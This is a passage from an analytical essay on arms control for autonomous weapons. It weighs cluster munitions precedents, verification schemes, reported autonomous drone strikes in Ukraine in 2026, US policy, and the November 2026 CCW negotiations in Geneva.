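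The gun crew chooses an area, and the submunition then selects and attacks a single vehicle within it. Whether the submunition is an autonomous weapon under the American definition depends partly on whether the crew has already selected a specific group of vehicles. The cluster munitions negotiators treated the ability to attack single vehicles as a safeguard because it reduces the need to saturate an area with explosives. A broad ban on autonomous weapons could therefore prohibit a feature that the cluster munitions ban requires of exempt munitions. However, Jenzen-Jones reports that older models still in service have only a limited ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones.

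Scharre and Lamberth think that negotiators could write such detailed exemptions because cluster munitions already existed, so they could count and weigh the submunitions. With a new technology, states have to guess at such details. In 1899 states banned projectiles that spread poison gas but did not mention canisters, and Germany exploited the gap in the First World War by releasing gas from them. Scharre and Lamberth therefore recommend that early rules address a weapon's purpose, as the ban on lasers designed to blind does, and leave out technical details that may change.

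That advice is hard to apply to autonomous weapons, because the same drone may be able to attack with or without a person's approval. But armies had used missile defenses with autonomous modes for decades, so negotiators should be able to write precise exemptions for those.

### Four responses to the problem of inspection

A missile that chooses its own target may look identical to one that cannot. Even if a government let inspectors read the missile's software, it could install a different version across its whole arsenal after they left, far faster than it could build forbidden missiles or nuclear plants. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that inspection will remain a weak safeguard unless states find a way to detect or prevent such updates.

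Nuclear inspectors have had better tools than those available for AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how a 1987 treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable measurement for AI. Researchers are studying what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

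Scharre and Lamberth suggest four responses. The first is to accept intrusive inspections anyway and try to improve them, for example with continuous monitoring or functions built into hardware. Governments would have to accept the risk of exposing their weapons' weaknesses to rivals.

Another option is to regulate visible features. If states fear swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all armed small drones, whatever their software. Cold War treaties did the same when they restricted whole classes of missiles instead of only those with nuclear warheads. But armies would also lose drones under full human control. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, had already pointed out that inspectors could easily verify a still broader ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles. About 40 countries had armed drones by 2024, when Altmann wrote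 in *Verification Is Possible* that "this train has left the station". A ban limited to small drones faces much the same resistance.

States could also regulate how the machines behave, for instance how an uncrewed warship acts near other ships. Rivals could observe this behavior without knowing anything about the software. But such rules would not work for hidden uses, such as AI in nuclear command, and a software update could change the behavior overnight.

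The last response is to restrict the chips that AI runs on. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, and in 2020 the United States cut the Chinese firm Huawei off from chips it needed for 5G networks. Restricting chips would help only if the forbidden weapon needed scarce chips or very large amounts of computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications. Chip controls are therefore better suited to the largest AI systems than to a drone that recognizes tanks.

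### Checking attacks afterwards

Gubrud and Altmann, both members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, agree that inspectors cannot prove in advance that a weapon has no autonomous mode. They propose checking after an attack whether a person controlled it.

Under their plan, the operator's console would record what the operator saw, the commands given and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The state would keep this record. A sealed device, called a "glass box" because its design would be public, would compute a short code, or hash, from the record and store it with the time. Altering even one bit of the record would produce a different hash, but nobody could reconstruct the record from the hash. The console would also send the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, as evidence that the console and the weapon were in contact at the time of the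 attack.

An international body would collect the codes regularly. Months later, when the information no longer mattered to the fighting, it could ask for the full record of a suspicious attack and check it against the code. Altmann suggests some grounds for suspicion, such as a swarm that splits into more groups than its operators could plausibly control, or reactions too fast for a person. He expects the added cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks.

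This is a serious answer to the problem of software updates, because it does not depend on what software was on the weapon when inspectors visited. But while the record can show that somebody pressed a button, it cannot show that the person had time to think. The method also does not help with weapons that a state never declares. Gubrud and Altmann admit that a state could secretly prepare an autonomous mode for use in a major war, though they argue that the necessary testing would be hard to hide. A weapon that loses its radio link could not attack at all under these rules, yet jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy. Altmann says that the method needs development and testing, and that the main obstacle is a lack of political will.

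Some bans have worked without a verification system. Gubrud and Altmann point to the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which states regularly respect although neither provides for checks. The cluster munitions convention has no routine inspections either. Its members report on the stocks they destroy, and a private group, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, watches for violations. Scharre and Lamberth agree that formal inspection is often unnecessary if states can see what others are doing. That is easier with cluster munitions, which leave unexploded bomblets behind, than with autonomous weapons.

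### Total bans and rules on use

Like Scharre's earlier work, the CNAS study supports the campaigners' view that complete bans outlast rules on use. The CCW's older rules on landmines and incendiary weapons were, in their words, "generally a miserable failure".

This counts against several of the skeptics' own proposals. Crootof's suggested protocol against autonomous weapons in cities is a rule on use. So is regulating how machines behave, which Scharre and Lamberth compare to old restrictions on bombing cities. Their table lists the 1907 version of those restrictions as a failure. The comparison counts less against peacetime rules on how ships approach each other, because Scharre and Lamberth find that complicated rules hold up better in peacetime. For wartime, their evidence favors a total ban, if states can agree on what it covers.

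They are less consistent about how well the cluster munitions ban has worked. In the text they call it "less successful" than the landmine ban, because fewer states joined and Syria, Saudi Arabia and Russia went on using the weapon, but in the summary table they grade both treaties "generally successful, with some exceptions". These judgments do not flatly contradict each other, since the first is a comparison, but they reflect different tests of success. By 2022 no member had used cluster munitions since joining, and 29 countries had destroyed their entire stocks. But in the wars where civilians were most exposed to the weapon, the armies using it belonged to states outside the treaty. The ban therefore looks like a better model when judged by its members' conduct than when judged by the conduct of the hold-out states.

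### The case for regulating early

Scharre and Lamberth's warning about new technology suggests waiting until states know what they are regulating. Neil Renic, a scholar of the ethics of war, saw risks in both waiting and acting early in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2019 post for the International Committee of the Red Cross. Rules written too soon may not fit the technology that emerges, but an arms race may follow if governments wait until some armies have deployed the weapons and benefited from them. Renic favored acting early despite the drawbacks. He thought the best opportunity comes at "viability", when people expect a battle-ready version soon, because negotiators can by then describe the weapon and armies do not yet depend on it.

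An early rule can also be useful after the technology has developed beyond what the rule covers. In 1868 a group of European states banned light explosive bullets. Britain later developed the dum-dum bullet, which expands in the body without exploding, and argued that the old ban did not cover it. Other governments saw the resemblance and banned expanding bullets in 1899, and Britain accepted the rule by 1907.

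The rules on bombing from the air took much longer. States let the 1899 ban lapse and never adopted the fuller rules drafted in 1923, though the League of Nations cited that draft when it condemned the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities in the 1930s. Governments agreed on detailed rules for air attacks in 1977. Scharre and Lamberth count the early attempts as failures, but a defender of early regulation could argue that they laid the groundwork for the 1977 rules.

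That defense is hard to disprove, since almost any failed treaty may turn out to have prepared the way for a later one. The early rules also did little for people in the cities bombed during the Second World War. Still, they weaken the inference that a treaty is worthless if the major powers ignore it at first. The 1899 ban on gas projectiles failed in the First World War, but states agreed to a broader protocol against using gas in 1925 and to a ban on possessing it, with intrusive inspections, in 1993. That took 94 years even though governments knew throughout what they meant by poison gas, and they have no such shared understanding of autonomous weapons.

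## How war and diplomacy have tested the argument since 2022

Neither Russia nor Ukraine has joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and both have used these weapons since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The United States, which hasn't joined either, sent Ukraine cluster munitions at least seven times between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Particle.news' *New Monitor Report Finds Over 1,200 Civilian Casualties From Cluster Munitions*.

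In August 2026 the State Department told Congress about a plan to move almost 50,000 more, all American-made, from Türkiye to Ukraine. According to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the Cluster Munition Coalition's latest yearly survey, a Bulgarian company would take part in the delivery. Bulgaria is a member of the convention, which forbids transfers.

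### The ban's record among members and hold-outs

Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026). Few recorded annual totals have been higher. The count for 2024 was 314, though many casualties go unreported every year. Ukraine accounted for 927 of the 2025 casualties. Attacks in Ukraine and Myanmar, neither of which has joined the ban, caused 946 of the 1,063 casualties, and submunitions left over from earlier attacks caused the other 117.

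Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used cluster munitions. None of them has joined the treaty banning them. Cluster munitions were also used in northern Mali, which is a member, but investigators could not confirm who used them.

By contrast, the coalition has confirmed no use by any member since governments adopted the treaty in 2008. Forty-two members have destroyed all the stocks they declared, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions. These governments can no longer fire those weapons or give them to an ally at war.

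In March 2025 Lithuania, which borders Russia and Belarus, became the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the Cluster Munition Coalition (2025), said the decision had already affected the Mine Ban Treaty and warned of a "wider domino effect". By September 2026 no other country had left the convention, and Vanuatu had joined, bringing the membership to 112.

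Events since 2022 have weakened the best evidence that stigma restrains hold-out states. Scharre and Lamberth had accepted that the 2008 treaty changed American policy. But in December 2025 the United States voted against the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the treaty, the first time it had done so since the votes began in 2015. Russia cast the only other vote against it. Three months earlier, Israel had signed a contract to make cluster munitions for the United States over three years.

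Of the 138 governments that voted for the resolution, 25 have not joined the convention, so some disapproval extends beyond its members. But a government gives up little by voting, and several of the states that have recently fought wars used cluster munitions anyway. It is also hard to attribute members' compliance to stigma alone, because they are legally bound to comply.

Renewed demand for cluster munitions during the war suggests that governments gave up something useful in 2008, yet all but one have stayed in the treaty. This complicates the skeptics' comparison. Horowitz and Macdonald had explained the landmine ban partly by the low military value of mines, and the same explanation seemed to fit the cluster munitions ban. The military value of cluster munitions did not prevent a ban, though it did make them attractive again to states outside the treaty.

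### Reports of killings by autonomous drones

When Horowitz and Macdonald wrote in 2017, campaigners against autonomous weapons had no victims to point to. On 10 June 2026 *New Scientist* reported that Ukraine had tested fully autonomous drones two years earlier, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that ten quadcopters flew toward the front near Bakhmut, cut their communications link and attacked the targets their software selected. Piloted drones sent afterwards to inspect the area showed "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to his account as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

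The claim depends heavily on Kokhanovskyy's word. Gerald Mako, a researcher on military AI, writes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and probably will not. Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy wants the government to change those rules, and he has a commercial interest in the subject because he is developing a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones.

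The evidence for a second case is more detailed. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The *New York Times* reported in August that the drone had been operating without any human control. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out what Ukrainian investigators and drone experts found in the wreckage of this and similar drones:

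- The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator.
- About six of them flew together, and none sent radio signals.
- Each contained an Nvidia minicomputer of a kind that costs a few hundred dollars.
- The minicomputer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted. It held terrain images for navigation, and its code showed what kinds of target the drone had learned to recognize.

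All of this comes from one side in the war. The article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians, though reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones.

Even if the investigators are right, the machine did not decide to kill those people. An operator had programmed it to fly to the gas station, where the software would choose something to hit, such as a propane tank. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before it reached its target. Under the American definition, lawyers could dispute whether the operator had selected the target by choosing the gas station. The same question arises with the sensor-fuzed shells that the cluster munitions convention exempts. But nobody was watching through the drone's camera, where they might have seen the danger and called off the attack.

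### Victims, cheap parts and wreckage

Campaigners can now name people who have reportedly died in autonomous attacks. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, uses both cases to argue for a treaty. But three civilian deaths are far fewer than the thousands on which the case against landmines rested, or the 927 casualties from cluster munitions in Ukraine in one year. They also resemble deaths from any other drone. Rosert and Sauer pointed out that autonomy leaves no characteristic wound, and in Zaporizhzhia only a forensic examination connected the deaths with autonomy.

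The minicomputers are a bigger problem for the earlier argument about hold-out states. Bergstrom had expected only the most advanced militaries to field autonomous weapons for some time, which would leave a standalone treaty with few relevant members. Nvidia does not sell the minicomputer in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). Hardware is therefore unlikely to keep smaller armies out for long. A lack of skill in training and testing the software may still keep them out, and the two reported users so far are countries with large drone industries and years of practice.

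If the weapons spread, a treaty without the major powers would have more armies to restrain and monitor. The resale market also confirms that restrictions on advanced chips can do little to limit small drones.

The investigation in Zaporizhzhia offers some hope on verification. Scharre and Lamberth had stressed how little an inspector can see from outside. In this case, investigators could see that the antenna was missing, and anyone who recovered the computer could examine its software. A more careful army could encrypt the computer and fit an antenna that it did not use. Mako expects verification to become harder, because drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. Gubrud and Altmann's plan for checking attacks afterwards relies on such records, although it would count a missing record against the state.

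The war has also shown why armies want some autonomy. Drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, and jamming can cut them off from their pilots. Horowitz says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that some Ukrainian weapons can finish an attack alone if they lose their link to the pilot in the last kilometer. He calls this "an absolute necessity" where jamming is heavy.

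In most of those strikes, however, a person still picks the target. Meduza reports that until the summer of 2026, armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to something an operator had already chosen. Most of the proven military value therefore comes from a kind of autonomy that a narrow treaty could permit. Both sides are now experimenting with greater autonomy. Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukraine has tested its own in Crimea.

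### How autonomous a weapon is

Horowitz returned to the definition problem in October 2026, this time with Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, who had also worked on the subject at the Pentagon. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, they write that people use "autonomous weapon" for anything from a cruise missile that can fly without GPS to a machine that decides whom to kill. When the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic clashed in early 2026, partly over the use of Anthropic's models in such weapons, they meant different things by the term.

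They propose asking how autonomous a weapon is, instead of whether it is autonomous. The answer depends on how much discretion the weapon has in selecting and attacking targets, which depends on both its technology and how people choose to use it. Patriot batteries have had some of this discretion since the 1980s.

Horowitz and Kahn also separate using a weapon from two earlier stages, deciding to begin an operation and choosing its targets. Some armies use AI to recommend targets in the second stage. This software is not a weapon, since people decide whether to accept a recommendation and then pass the target to whoever operates the weapon.

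A scale describes the technology better than a simple yes or no, and it fits the Zaporizhzhia drone well, since its operator chose the gas station and left the rest to the software. But a scale makes a treaty harder to write because it offers no focal point of the kind Scharre and Lamberth recommend. States can still draw a line on a scale if they have something to measure, as the cluster munitions negotiators did with the number and weight of submunitions, but nobody has found a comparable way to measure a machine's discretion.

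Drawing on the fighting, Mako advises the United States against a binding total ban, which its adversaries might ignore, and prefers international standards for testing, evaluation and accountability. He also wants the Pentagon to say more clearly when people may leave a decision to the machine. But states that reject or ignore a ban could do the same with international standards.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks new binding law is the only solution. He disagrees with lawyers who hold that commanders are already responsible for whatever their weapons do. He argues that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, and that the operators in Zaporizhzhia had chosen a category of target rather than a particular victim. A commander who launches a drone into a jammed area, where nobody can see what it finds, is therefore unlikely to be prosecuted. He would place duties on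 the states that field unpredictable weapons and make the companies that build them liable for harm.

### American policy since 2023

The United States has preferred voluntary commitments. In 2023 the State Department issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which *Part I — The Policy Debate*, a newsletter for competitive debaters, describes as a companion to the revised Pentagon directive. Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye and every member of the European Union signed it, according to Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026). The declaration creates no legal duty, and most of these signatories were already American allies.

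By early 2026 even voluntary texts had become hard to agree on. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, the United States, China, Russia and Israel refused to sign a joint declaration at a summit in Spain on responsible military AI. Horowitz warned soon afterwards that UN talks on binding rules risked becoming disconnected from what armies were doing. The refusal also counts against the skeptics' hope that the major powers would accept modest rules more readily than a ban.

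Bergstrom wanted to base a treaty on a strengthened version of the Pentagon's directive. But a 2026 presidential memorandum told the executive branch to speed up its use of AI in war and gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

Congress has shown more interest in limits. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules that emphasize human judgment and responsibility, though Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The existing policy also promises less than many people suppose. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the policy has never required a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack.

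### What the campaign now asks for

The coalition that began in 2013 by demanding a preemptive ban now asks for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The International Committee of the Red Cross likewise wants states to prohibit unpredictable systems outright. Norway, which led the way to the cluster munitions ban, asked the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2026 for a "strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Scharre had once noted that Norway was not on the list of governments that supported a ban.

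This brings the campaign closer to its critics. Crootof had asked for binding rules without a total ban, and Scharre had considered a ban limited to weapons that target people. A mixed treaty could exempt missile defenses, which would remove one of the strongest military objections. The remaining dispute is largely about where to draw the line between the two groups of weapons and whether the rules should be binding. Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, writing in Transformer, describes the UN debate as stuck on the second question.

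The compromise would permit some autonomous weapons under conditions, so it loses part of the advantage that both Human Rights Watch and the skeptics had seen in complete bans. Inspectors would have to establish how an army had used a weapon, and even showing that the weapon was autonomous may be hard.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

On 4 September 2026 the CCW's group of governmental experts adopted a report on nearly three years of talks. It contains an agreed characterization of lethal autonomous weapons, which Horowitz and Kahn distinguish from a definition. The subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) raises the question of whether this was "Consensus Without Agreement". Negotiators had still reached the kind of rough common understanding that the landmine and cluster munitions talks began with.

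The CCW's review conference, due to meet from 16 to 20 November, was then to decide what the experts should do with it. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries from different regions had wanted a draft in 2027, after twenty-five days of talks. Stop Killer Robots also demanded a one-year deadline and called any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources".

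In the General Assembly committee on 29 October, 163 countries voted for the CCW to begin negotiating "an instrument" on these weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained. China, which campaigners usually count among the hold-out states, did not vote against.

The vote overstates support for a treaty, because an instrument does not have to be binding. A better measure is the campaign's count during the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Rosert and Sauer had found only 30 states in favor of a ban in 2020. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a binding instrument is a milder demand than a ban, but a broad group of governments now wants binding rules of some kind.

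The United States and Russia went to Geneva opposed to negotiating limits on autonomous weapons, according to *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026). Both had said they preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol.

Because the CCW decides by consensus, either of them could block a mandate to negotiate, or later stop a finished text from becoming law. Løvold reports that Belgium had warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW.

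A similar failure in 2006 led Norway to start the cluster munitions process outside the CCW. Supporters of binding rules on autonomous weapons could do the same, with more initial support than Norway had. But some of the 98 states might not follow them out of the CCW, and the United States and Russia would almost certainly stay away.
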